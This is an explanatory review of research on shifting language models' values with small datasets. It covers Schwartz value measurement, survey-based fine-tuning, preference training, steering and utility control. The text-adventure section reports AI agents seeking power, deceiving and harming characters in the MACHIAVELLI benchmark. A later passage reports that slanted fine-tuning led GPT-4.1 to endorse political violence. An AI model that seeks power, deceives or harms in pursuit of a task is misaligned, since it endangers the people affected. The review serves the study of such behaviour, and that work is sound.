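# Shifting a language model's values with little data: methods, reliability and side effects

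## What counts as a model's values and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People ask such programs for advice and let them act on their behalf, and many of these requests have no neutral answer. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who wants career advice. The reply has to weigh a secure income against personal fulfilment and family expectations, and it will favour some of these over others. Developers shape such preferences during training, usually with large sets of examples. Newer research tries to shift them with far less data, either by briefly training the model further on survey answers, texts or pairs of replies, or by changing the numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers then want to know whether the shift appears in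 other tasks, whether it lasts, and what else in the model changed with it.

In this research, a value is a standard that guides choices, and it shows in which option a model favours when considerations conflict. Conflict matters because a reply that praises both honesty and kindness doesn't show which the model would put first when they clash. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Milton Rokeach on this point, who held that values become most apparent under challenge. Since one reply is weak evidence, researchers look for a consistent tilt across many questions and situations. This definition leaves open whether a model holds values as people do, or wants anything. Huang and colleagues, for example, judge values from observable patterns in replies and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties.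 A model's value profile is its list of scores on a whole set of values, and the target value is the one an experimenter intends to strengthen or weaken.

### The Schwartz circle and its questionnaire

Most of the experiments take their set of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 proposed ten basic values that he expected people in all societies to recognise. Schwartz (2022) describes values as standards that people rank by importance, and says people are seldom aware of them until an action would promote one value and go against another.

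The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so a single act can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) is next to universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and power (control over people and resources) is opposite universalism. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

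The boundaries between values are a matter of convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, compare the circle of values to the continuum of colours. They divided it into 19 narrower values and tested the division on 6,059 people from ten countries. The finer division can matter a good deal for predicting attitudes. In a study they cite from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security highly tended to expect harm from immigration, but valuing personal security did not predict that expectation.

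Language-model researchers mostly use a version with 20 values. As Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, explain, it comes from Kiesel and colleagues, who in 2022 added "Universalism: Objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view, to the 19. Abootorabi and colleagues space the 20 values evenly, 18 degrees apart, and express how well two values should go together as

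$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k),$$

where $k$ is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round. Benevolence: Caring and Universalism: Concern are one step apart, which gives 0.95. Power: Resources and Universalism: Concern are ten steps apart, which gives −1. The theory itself supplies the order of the values; the equal steps are a simplification. And the circle summarises how people answer, so whether a model's values move together in the same way is something experiments have to find out.

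The Portrait Values Questionnaire is the usual way to measure people's values. Each item describes someone in a sentence or two, and respondents mark how similar that person is to them, usually on a scale from 1 to 6. "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" is an item for conformity. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, of which only the longest separates the 19 values. To score the 57-item version, one averages the three items for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all 57 (*AI and My Values*, 2026). The subtraction corrects for a habit of marking everything high or low, so the scores show the respondent's relative priorities. A model that answers 5 to every item therefore scores 0 on every value. Even among people, the scores for single values are noisy. The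 average internal consistency (how well the items for one value agree, with 1 as the maximum) is 0.57 for the 21-item version and 0.72 for the 57-item version.

Moral foundations theory is an alternative to Schwartz's scheme. Its revised form distinguishes care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. It groups these six into families but names no opposed pairs, so it predicts less about which values should weaken when another strengthens. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection, that a survey statement about enjoying life's pleasures presumes an agent with coherent preferences and suits a chat assistant poorly. They prefer "AI values", traits that can show in a reply, such as empathy, honesty and curiosity. Huang and colleagues had earlier collected 3,307 such labels from 308,210 conversations with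 Anthropic's Claude models. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common, each present in about 23% of the conversations. These labels describe what assistants write, but there is no theory of how curiosity and fairness, for example, should relate, and some of the labels are closer to manner than to priority.

### Three ways to measure a value

A single dispute can be used for all three kinds of measurement. *Survey-to-Behavior* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. A close friend with money troubles asks the writer for a large loan. The writer, who has only just got out of debt, refuses, and the friend calls that being a bad friend. The paper classifies the case under Security: Personal, and the obvious competing value is care for the friend. These two values are seven steps apart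 on the 20-value circle (T = −0.59), so they conflict but are not exact opposites.

The least resource-intensive method is a survey. Nie and colleagues show the model a statement and ask it to rate how much the statement motivates its actions, using a single digit from 1 ("hardly ever") to 6 ("consistently"). In the loan case, the statement might be about the importance of staying out of debt. The model's score for personal security is its average rating over many such statements, in several wordings.

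It is easy to agree that debt is bad when no friend is asking for money, and questionnaire items leave that situation out. The format also distorts answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models given yes/no questions lean towards "no" whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. A more serious problem is that the items reveal what they test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranked the ten values in eight open models by questionnaire, and again by how probable each model made various ready-written replies to real users' queries. Two versions of the questionnaire had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with each other (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), but the correlation between the 40-item version and the reply probabilities was only 0.31. When Song and colleagues reworded the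 items to hide their subject, the models' answers within each value became less consistent. People's scores on the questionnaire did predict which of the same replies they found close to their own thinking, so the weak match in models is not simply the result of a bad questionnaire. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that models' self-descriptions fail to predict what they do in concrete scenarios, which matters later for judging whether a trained value carries over.

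Conflict scenarios include a competing consideration, such as the friend in the loan story. Liu and colleagues define such a scenario as $(d, A, v_1, v_2)$, where $d$ is a description, $A$ is a set of two possible actions, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are values that support different actions. In the loan story, security supports refusing and care supports lending. Nie and colleagues ask the model to judge the writer instead of choosing an action. A model with a strong commitment to personal security should clear the writer, and one with a weak commitment should blame them. They measure the probability the model gives to each verdict, so they can detect a shift too small to change the answer.

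A single scenario is weak evidence of a model's values, so researchers generate many. Liu and colleagues wrote scenarios for 2,029 pairs of values and kept 11,188 scenarios after a quality check. A value's score is its average across all the values it was paired with. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) derived 12 pairs of opposed values from the Schwartz circle and turned them into 1,440 questions for ten models.

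A choice between two values shows only their relative strength. If the model sides with the writer, it may place a high value on security or a low value on care, or it may have another motive, such as the view that people may do as they like with their own money. Two fixed options also exclude the answer many people would give, which is to lend a smaller sum. Someone must also decide which value each story is about. Nie and colleagues left that to the model GPT-4o, which broadened Conformity: Interpersonal from politeness, its meaning in their survey statements, to relationships in general. The measured priority also depends on how the question is asked. Zhang and colleagues told models to argue for one side of a conflict or the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was higher than with a neutral question when the model argued for it and lower when the model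 argued against it.

The remaining method lets the model write freely. The model advises the person who refused the loan, and a second model, the judge, lists the values in the advice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) runs the judge in two passes. The judge first marks which of the ten Schwartz values are present, then scores whether the text encourages each one (+1), discourages it (−1) or discusses it neutrally (0). The second pass is needed because the model can write warmly about friendship and still advise keeping the money.

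Of the three, this comes closest to ordinary use, and it rests entirely on the judge. Reported agreement with people varies a lot:

- Rakshit and colleagues obtained a kappa (agreement beyond chance, at most 1) of about 0.62 between judge and annotators, where two annotators reached 0.75 on presence and 0.81 on stance.
- The judge of Zhang and colleagues matched human raters about as well as the raters matched one another, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.80.
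- In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 3,060 paired ratings of how strongly a reply shows a value correlated at only 0.48.

Language models make systematic errors when they label the values in a text. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked for the main Schwartz value in each. The models named it in 68% of cases and had it among their top three in 89%. Half of the errors were a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle, about twice the share expected from the models' general labelling tendencies. Some confusions run mostly one way: the models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but made the reverse error in only 2.9%. Human labels are an imperfect reference too, since two annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts. These confusions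 make value shifts harder to interpret. If training for universalism appears to raise benevolence too, the two values may be linked in the trained model, or the judge may be mistaking one for the other.

Model judges and human readers can also disagree about a value that every assistant shows by default. Arora and colleagues asked people to confirm values that a model had detected in replies. People confirmed violence in 99% of cases, curiosity in 54% and empathy in 38%. The model may label a kind word to the refused friend as empathy when a reader would consider it good manners.

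### How researchers change a model, and with how much data

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A base model has learned to continue text. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. Experiments on models' values can start from either type.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. To weaken the value a model places on personal security, an example could pair a statement about avoiding debt with a rating of 1.

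Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. One reply might tell the writer to protect their savings and the other to lend the money. Training increases the margin

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_0$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The preferred answer thus gains relative to the other, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began.

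Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. It works with both SFT and DPO. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At rank 4, the setting Arora and colleagues used, these two matrices hold 32,768 numbers in total, about 0.2% as many as the original.

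A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every piece of the text. These vectors are called activations and, unlike the model's weights, they are recomputed for every input. Activation steering multiplies a fixed steering vector by a number called the steering strength and adds the result to the activations during generation. It doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to its former behaviour as soon as the addition stops.

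"Little data" can mean several things. Nie and colleagues wrote 594 distinct statements, about 30 for each of 20 values, but combined them with differently worded prompts to make 16,000 training samples. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 preference pairs per value for DPO and started from 5,000 prompts per value for SFT. Arora and colleagues used between 637 pairs (for violence) and 66,509 (for empathy), so differences in their results between values may partly reflect different amounts of training. Steering trains no weights, but most steering methods still need contrasting examples to compute the direction. Abootorabi and colleagues assembled about 26,000 such examples for the 20 values, and in one check they recomputed the vectors from 200 examples per value.

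## Fine-tuning a model on its answers to a value survey

A survey that measures a model's values can also supply training data. The experimenter collects the model's ratings, changes those for one value, and trains the model to reproduce the altered set. Nie and colleagues tried this in August 2025 on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B (Meta), Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) and Falcon3 7B (Technology Innovation Institute). In October 2026 they published a thorough revision under a new title, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. It merges the 2025 version's 20 values into Schwartz's original ten, repeats the main experiments, adds new ones and draws a more cautious conclusion. The 2025 version is still useful because it keeps the narrower values separate and includes attempts to change several values at once.

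### The training data

Nie and colleagues prompted a language model to write short first-person statements about everyday life, each expressing one value. One statement for self-direction reads, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies." With reworded prompts, the 594 statements make 16,000 training samples.

The model first rates each survey statement from 1 to 6 several times, and the majority vote becomes its baseline rating. To weaken self-direction, for example, Nie and colleagues change the baseline ratings of the self-direction statements to 1 and keep the rest. They then use LoRA to train the model to output these ratings, each a single digit. The unchanged ratings are meant to keep the other values from shifting. A separate run for each value produces a set of copies of the model, each with one value lowered.

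They also train a control model on the unaltered baseline ratings, to separate the effect of lowering a value from the effect of training a chat model to answer in digits. But the control isn't trained to answer 1 to statements it used to rate highly. If that training made a model more negative in general, the change would look like a change in the target value.

This method needs little new data. When Nie and colleagues lower one of the 20 values, only about 30 statements get a new rating, and these account for roughly 800 of the 16,000 samples. The rest repeat the model's existing answers. Nobody has to write or compare replies, and a run takes about three hours on one graphics processor. The change to the model may still be large, because the 2026 version allows up to ten passes through the samples and uses LoRA at rank 256, which trains 64 times as many numbers as the rank-4 example given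 earlier.

### Results on the survey itself

Fine-tuning changes the models' survey answers as intended. In the 2025 version, ratings of the target value on statements held out from training fell by an average of 2.03 points in Llama, 2.24 in Qwen and 1.87 in Falcon, out of a possible five. In the 2026 version, the average falls were 2.39, 2.56 and 2.26. Ratings of the other values moved much less, by an average of 0.56 points in either direction in Llama, 0.18 in Qwen and 0.31 in Falcon. Llama is the least precise of the three. When Nie and colleagues lowered its ratings of security, its ratings of the other values moved by 0.89 points on average.

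Scores on tests of general ability fell slightly, by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.2 to 2.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on survey data can do more damage. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on the World Values Survey alone can interfere with a model's factual knowledge and make its portrayals of different cultures more alike. It also reports that adding short scenarios about social norms makes these portrayals more distinct again.

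A fall in the model's ratings of held-out statements shows little, because the test prompts come from the same family as the training prompts and ask for the same kind of digit. The model only needs to recognise that a statement is about security and answer 1. Song and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such a change extends beyond the questionnaire. When they told models to answer as a person with a certain trait, such as age or sex, the questionnaire scores shifted much as they do among real people, but the probabilities of replies to ordinary queries showed no such shift.

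An older experiment had a similar result. In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on arguments and questionnaire-style ratings to reproduce the value profiles of 128 groups of Europeans. They compared it with the untrained model, which got the target profile and a definition of each value in its prompt. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, training cut the error from 0.189 to 0.034, where 0 is a perfect match. But when the models had to say whether they would act as described in everyday situations, their errors were nearly the same (0.071 and 0.073). Training did help with opinions on politics and society, where the error fell from 0.137 to 0.099. Success on the questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to success on other tests. The same may not be true of Nie and colleagues' models, because Kang and colleagues wanted to predict what people think and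 trained whole profiles instead of single values.

### Probability gain on Reddit disputes

Nie and colleagues therefore tested their models on the Reddit disputes described earlier. GPT-4o had assigned each dispute a value, and it also decided which verdict someone who holds that value strongly would give and which verdict someone who holds it weakly would give. A verdict can be that the writer was in the wrong, that the writer was not in the wrong, or neutral. The researchers computed the probability each tested model assigned to each verdict and rescaled the three probabilities to add up to 1.

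Probability gain measures how far these probabilities move towards the verdict of someone who holds the value weakly. As the 2026 version defines it,

$$PG = \Delta p_{\text{weak}} - \Delta p_{\text{strong}} + w\,\Delta p_{\text{third}},$$

where each $\Delta p$ is the change in a verdict's probability compared with the baseline model, "weak" and "strong" refer to the verdicts of people who hold the value weakly or strongly, and "third" is the remaining verdict. The main analysis sets $w$ to 0.5, which gives partial credit for movement to the remaining verdict. A stricter check sets it to 0.

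In the loan dispute, strong concern for personal security favours clearing the writer and weak concern favours blaming them. In an invented example, the baseline model gives 70% to clearing the writer, 20% to blaming them and 10% to the neutral verdict, and training changes these to 60%, 25% and 15%. The probability gain is then 5 + 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5%, or 15% under the stricter scoring. Clearing the writer is still the most probable verdict.

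The percentages also make the shifts in probability look larger than they are, because the measure adds the drop in one answer's probability to the rise in the other's. If 10 percentage points move from clearing the writer to blaming them, the measured gain is 20%.

In the 2025 version, the average gains, weighted by the number of posts for each value, were 2.9% for Llama, 11.4% for Qwen and 0.9% for Falcon. Falcon's survey score therefore fell by nearly two points while its verdicts barely changed on average. Results for some single values went in opposite directions in different models. Lowering personal security produced a gain of 34.4% in Qwen but −6.4% in Falcon, so Falcon became more inclined to judge as someone devoted to personal security would.

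The 2026 version found larger gains. The table gives the fall in the survey rating followed by the probability gain in percent, under the stricter scoring.

| Value lowered | Posts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 2.37 / +24.8 | 2.96 / +8.6 | 1.84 / +14.7 |
| Stimulation | 13 | 2.21 / +22.4 | 3.25 / +34.2 | 3.27 / +10.8 |
| Hedonism | 20 | 0.58 / +15.5 | 0.30 / +18.6 | 0.00 / +16.2 |
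| Achievement | 95 | 3.30 / +18.5 | 2.60 / +40.8 | 3.02 / +17.1 |
| Power | 243 | 1.57 / +6.3 | 1.86 / +8.0 | 1.50 / +4.3 |
| Security | 500 | 3.07 / +11.3 | 2.99 / +59.7 | 2.76 / +9.2 |
| Conformity | 500 | 1.88 / −2.7 | 3.13 / −0.6 | 2.32 / +1.7 |
| Tradition | 31 | 2.65 / −4.0 | 1.68 / −1.2 | 2.13 / −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.57 / +8.0 | 3.53 / +13.8 | 2.58 / +3.1 |
| Universalism | 500 | 2.66 / +7.7 | 3.32 / +15.2 | 3.22 / +0.9 |
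| Average (gains weighted by posts) | 2,902 | 2.39 / +9.7 | 2.56 / +18.9 | 2.26 / +6.1 |

The models rank in the same order as in 2025, and Falcon's reversal on security no longer appears. It isn't clear how much of the improvement is real, because merging values changed both the training runs and the grouping of the posts. Qwen's lead also depends heavily on security, which accounts for more than half of the model's average gain. Without it, the averages for Qwen and Llama would be 10.4% and 9.4%.

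The two numbers in each cell are surprisingly weakly related. Qwen's survey score for conformity fell by 3.13 points, but its verdicts didn't change. Falcon's survey score for hedonism didn't fall at all, yet its verdicts showed a gain of 16.2%. This may be chance, since only 20 posts are about hedonism, but the training could also be changing verdicts through something other than the target value. For example, a model that became more likely to blame people in general would show a gain for values whose strong holders usually clear the writer, as in the loan dispute. It would show a loss for values whose strong holders usually blame the writer, which is probably common for conformity and tradition. That explanation fits much of the table, but not so well the gains for benevolence, since people who care strongly about others would presumably blame a selfish writer more often. One could test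 it by, for example, training a model to value tradition less and scoring it on the posts about security.

Strengthening a value was harder than weakening it. When Nie and colleagues set the target ratings to 6 instead of 1, the verdicts moved in the intended direction by an average of only 3.6% in Llama, 2.1% in Qwen and 0.6% in Falcon (with $w$ at 0.5). For security and universalism, Qwen's verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues point out that the models already rate most of the values highly, so there is little room to raise them. This limits the method's practical use, because developers will more often want to strengthen a value than weaken it.

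The revision also compares the method with preference pairs and steering vectors made from the same survey statements. Both mostly produced average gains near or below zero, but the statements may be poorly suited to those methods.

### Does the wording of the statements explain the differences?

In 2025 Nie and colleagues attributed the uneven results to differences in how well the survey statements match the disputes. Their clearest example is interpersonal conformity, which refers to politeness in the survey statements but to relationships in general in the disputes. A model could therefore learn to give politeness less weight without changing how it judges a quarrel between sisters.

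A poor match between the statements and the posts is a plausible explanation for the conformity result, but it can't explain the reversal on personal security. All three models learned from the same statements and judged the same posts, yet the change was +34.4% in Qwen and −6.4% in Falcon.

The 2026 version tests the more specific idea that a value carries over better if the statements describe it as something a person does. Nie and colleagues counted words that suggest action, such as "choose", "pursue" and "support", and words that suggest restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "respect". Words of restraint appear in 74.5% of the conformity statements, but in fewer than 19% of the statements in the parts of the Schwartz circle outside conservation.

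The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements as actions, with instructions to keep the value the same, and trained the models again. With $w$ at 0.5, the gain for conformity rose from −3.6% to 3.6% in Falcon, from −2.4% to 2.8% in Llama and from −3.0% to 2.0% in Qwen. They also rewrote the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism to express an attitude more than an action. For example, they changed the self-direction statement about setting one's own goals to say that clear personal goals are important. The gains for these values fell in all three models, with the largest drop for universalism in Qwen, from 14.6% to −11.8%.

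This is the strongest evidence in the study, because Nie and colleagues changed the wording on purpose and the results moved as predicted in both directions. It shows that two sets of statements about the same value, with the same ratings, can have quite different effects, so anyone who uses the method would have to try several wordings. But the improvement for conformity is small, and Falcon's original conformity result depends on the scoring. It is −3.6% when $w$ is 0.5 and 1.7% when $w$ is 0.

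Security is an exception. The list of restraint words includes "safe", "safety", "secure" and "security", which statements about security can hardly avoid. Even excluding conformity, nearly half of the conservation statements contain words from the list. Yet security has positive gains in all three models and by far the largest gain in Qwen. The wording, like the match with the disputes, is the same for every model, so it can't explain why security gains 59.7% in Qwen and 11.3% in Llama.

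### Problems with the verdicts

All of these gains depend on GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o chose the wrong value for a dispute, or the wrong verdict for someone who holds that value strongly, a real change in the model would look like no change or a reversal. Two paid annotators checked 290 posts and rated the labels from 1 to 5. The value labels averaged 4.1 and the verdict labels 4.4. The annotators' ratings were within one point more than 90% of the time, but identical for only 58% of the value labels and 72% of the verdict labels. The labels are good enough for an average over 500 posts, but they are a weak basis for a conclusion about stimulation, hedonism or tradition, which have 13 to 31 posts each.

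A separate problem is that models' verdicts on such disputes are unstable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four larger models 2,939 disputes from the same forum and varied how the story was told or how they asked for the verdict. Repeating the identical question changed 8.3% of the verdicts on average. Telling the same story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, and moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message (which sets the model's general task) changed 22.5%. When the models could write advice freely, the share of replies that blamed only the person who posted the dispute fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

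Nie and colleagues compare models under the same prompt, so this instability alone doesn't create a probability gain. But it makes it hard to tell what a gain on a forced choice between three labels means for ordinary use, where a person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot gets several paragraphs of advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that models are far more lenient when they answer in that form, so a shift of a few points towards blame could easily disappear.

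### Text adventure games

The remaining test requires the model to act. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes, and in each scene the player chooses from a list of actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain its three measures of harmful play:

- Power-seeking adds up the player's influence through physical energy, money, other characters' well-being and social standing.
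- Ethical violations are acts such as deception, theft and killing.
- Disutility counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off.

Scores are relative to a player that chooses at random, which scores 100, and lower is better. In ten of the games, an agent that Mujtaba and colleagues trained to collect as many points as possible scored 164 for power-seeking, 162 for violations and 177 for disutility. Llama 2 7B, an older small language model, scored 101, 104 and 98, and earned hardly more points than the random player. Nie and colleagues' models are newer and may play better, but if they also play almost at random, they have no ruthless strategy for value training to remove.

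In 2025 Nie and colleagues trained each model towards four value profiles, including some meant to reduce power-seeking and violations. In Qwen, these profiles reduced power-seeking by about 20% and disutility by about 47%, but the fall in power-seeking came from only one of its four components, influence over well-being. In Llama, the same profiles left both power-seeking and violations above the baseline, while Falcon hardly changed.

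Survey training changed survey answers in all three models, but it produced large changes in both the Reddit verdicts and the games only in Qwen. In Llama, it made the behaviour it was supposed to reduce more frequent. A developer couldn't have known beforehand which outcome to expect. These results, from Nie and colleagues' own tables, don't support their original conclusion that the effect of survey training generalises broadly. The 2026 version of the paper drops that claim and describes carry-over as strongly dependent on the model and the value.

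For the revision, Nie and colleagues lowered one value at a time in the games. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, by 7.3 in Qwen, 3.1 in Llama and 9.6 in Falcon. This makes sense, since the prompt tells the player to complete achievements and maximise points. Violations also fell, by 5.0, 0.5 and 1.4 respectively. The models may have become a little more scrupulous, or done less harm because they pursued the game's goals less effectively.

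Fine-tuning the models to value power less mostly failed to reduce their power-seeking. The power-seeking score stayed the same in Qwen, rose by 5.5 in Llama and fell by 1.7 in Falcon, and Llama also committed more violations. Nie and colleagues explain that their survey statements about power describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the benchmark counts power-seeking and harm during a game. If this explanation is right, a survey built on Schwartz's idea of power is poorly suited to reducing the kind of power-seeking that worries safety researchers.

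Some of these changes could come from the answer format rather than the model's values. Survey training teaches a model to answer with a single digit, and a model with a lowered value has learned to answer 1 more often than the control has. The game prompt also requires a single whole number, the number of the chosen action, so a tendency to answer 1 would change how the model plays, whatever its values. Shuffling the order of the actions and comparing how often each model picks action 1 would show whether this happens.

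## Fine-tuning on choices, texts and preference pairs

Survey ratings provide little information as training examples, because a single digit doesn't show how someone who holds a value would answer a question or choose between two goods. Written answers, choices between outcomes, pairs of replies and records of people's decisions show more of this, but a model trained on them can learn their tone, length or format instead of the value.

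### Eighty written answers

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes work done at OpenAI before chat assistants were common. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3-family base models, with 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 80 question-answer pairs.

Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics, including health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for example, was that beauty and likeability are subjective. Of the 80 questions in their dataset, 70 covered broad subjects ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?") and only ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset*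 (2021) reports that the whole set was about 120 kilobytes.

The test had 40 new questions, and three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model wrote it. For the largest model, the average rating rose from 2.88 before training to 3.92 after. The gain was large for human characteristics (2.55 to 4.35) and small for terrorism (3.26 to 3.47). On 18 tests of ability, the trained model scored within about two percentage points of the original.

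Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the models hadn't simply memorised answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that fine-tuning drew on text of the desired kind that was already in GPT-3's original training data. That would explain why 80 examples were enough and why larger models improved more.

It is less clear how much of the improvement concerns values. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists, while the trained one advised seeing a doctor. A model could make much of that improvement by learning to answer questions calmly and directly. Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages of good prose, and these models' toxicity scores fell between those of the original models and those of the models trained on values. But the passages were not answers to questions, so the control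 doesn't separate the effect of the answers' positions from the effect of their format. The same problem affects their estimate of how many examples are needed. They tracked punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question, and these measures levelled off at around 60 examples. That is an estimate for learning a format, and learning a value may take more or fewer examples.

A better control would keep the format and reverse the positions. Solaiman and Dennison suggested this but didn't run it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with factually defensible answers that leaned either left or right. Each version shifted the model in the direction of its slant on unrelated topics such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. The slant of the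 answers therefore has an effect separate from that of the format.

Graham and colleagues also test whether placing the examples in the prompt works as well as training on them, a question Solaiman and Dennison left open. Both methods shifted the model in the same direction, but fine-tuning shifted it further, in some cases as far as endorsing political violence. Fine-tuning meant to change one value may therefore change the model's whole outlook, even when the data passes a moderation filter.

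### Choices between outcomes

A choice between two outcomes gives a model almost no style to copy. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and accept only "A" or "B". The outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers ask each question with the outcomes in both orders, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter each time.

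From many such choices they estimate the model's utilities, numbers that are higher for the outcomes it tends to choose. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, converts the scaled difference into a probability, which is 50% when the averages are equal. Unlike a value profile, these utilities rank concrete outcomes and don't show which value is behind a choice.

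Mazeika and colleagues call the deliberate changing of these numbers utility control. Their target is a simulated citizens' assembly, modelled on the real assemblies in which randomly selected people deliberate about a public question. The method has four steps:

1. They pair up 373 outcomes to make 12,746 questions, and keep 2,550 of these for testing.
2. For each question they draw six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state. They make each person a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability.
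3. Llama 3.3 70B answers the question as each of the six. The share that chooses the first outcome becomes the target $p$, so four votes out of six give 0.67.
4. They use SFT to bring the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, into line with these shares.

The training minimises

$$-p\log P(o_1) - (1-p)\log P(o_2) + \sum_l \lVert h_l - h_l^0\rVert^2.$$

In the first two terms, $P(o_1)$ and $P(o_2)$ are the model's probabilities of answering with the letter of the first or second outcome. The sum of these two terms is lowest when the probabilities equal the vote shares, so the model learns how divided the assembly was as well as which side won. To limit side effects, the last term penalises any difference between the activations $h_l$ at each layer and the original model's, $h_l^0$, on ordinary instructions.

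On the test questions, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The test is easier than it looks because Mazeika and colleagues divided the questions, but not the outcomes, between training and testing. The average outcome appears in about 55 training questions, so a model could score well by learning roughly where each of the 373 outcomes ranks, without learning anything that applies to new ones.

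Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the model's free answers agree with its utilities. One question asks which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. Utility maximisation is the share of such questions on which the model names the option it gives the highest utility. It fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after the training. They describe it as mostly preserved, but it dropped by almost a fifth, and even before the training the model's free answers departed from its forced choices nearly two times out of three. The measure also compares the free answers only with the model's own utilities, so it can't show whether they moved towards the assembly's preferences.

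The political result is better evidence of carry-over. Mazeika and colleagues estimated language models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals and plotted the models on a map with simulated politicians. Most of the models were close together, which fits earlier reports that language models lean left. After utility control, Llama 3.1 8B showed visibly less political bias on this map. But they give no figure for the change, and they used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate both the citizens who supplied the training targets and the politicians used as reference points. The simulated citizens were also equally likely to be Democrats or Republicans, so training on their choices would be expected to move a model towards the middle.

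The experiment covers one small model and tests only short answers. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether the model acts differently in longer tasks, such as carrying out a project with tools, or whether the new preferences survive further training. They motivate the method partly by showing that models value human lives in different countries unequally, but they don't report whether the method corrects this. The simulated citizens also vote without first discussing the question, although discussion is the main reason for holding a real assembly.

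### Values learned from ordinary training data

In these experiments, researchers chose the data to change a model's values or opinions. Most training data serves other purposes, and *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examines how such data affects a model's values. The paper measures stances on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. These stances are closer to opinions than to priorities among values. A model answers 50 questions per topic, five times each, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The model's score for a stance is the average probability that GPT-4o assigns to it, from 0 to 1.

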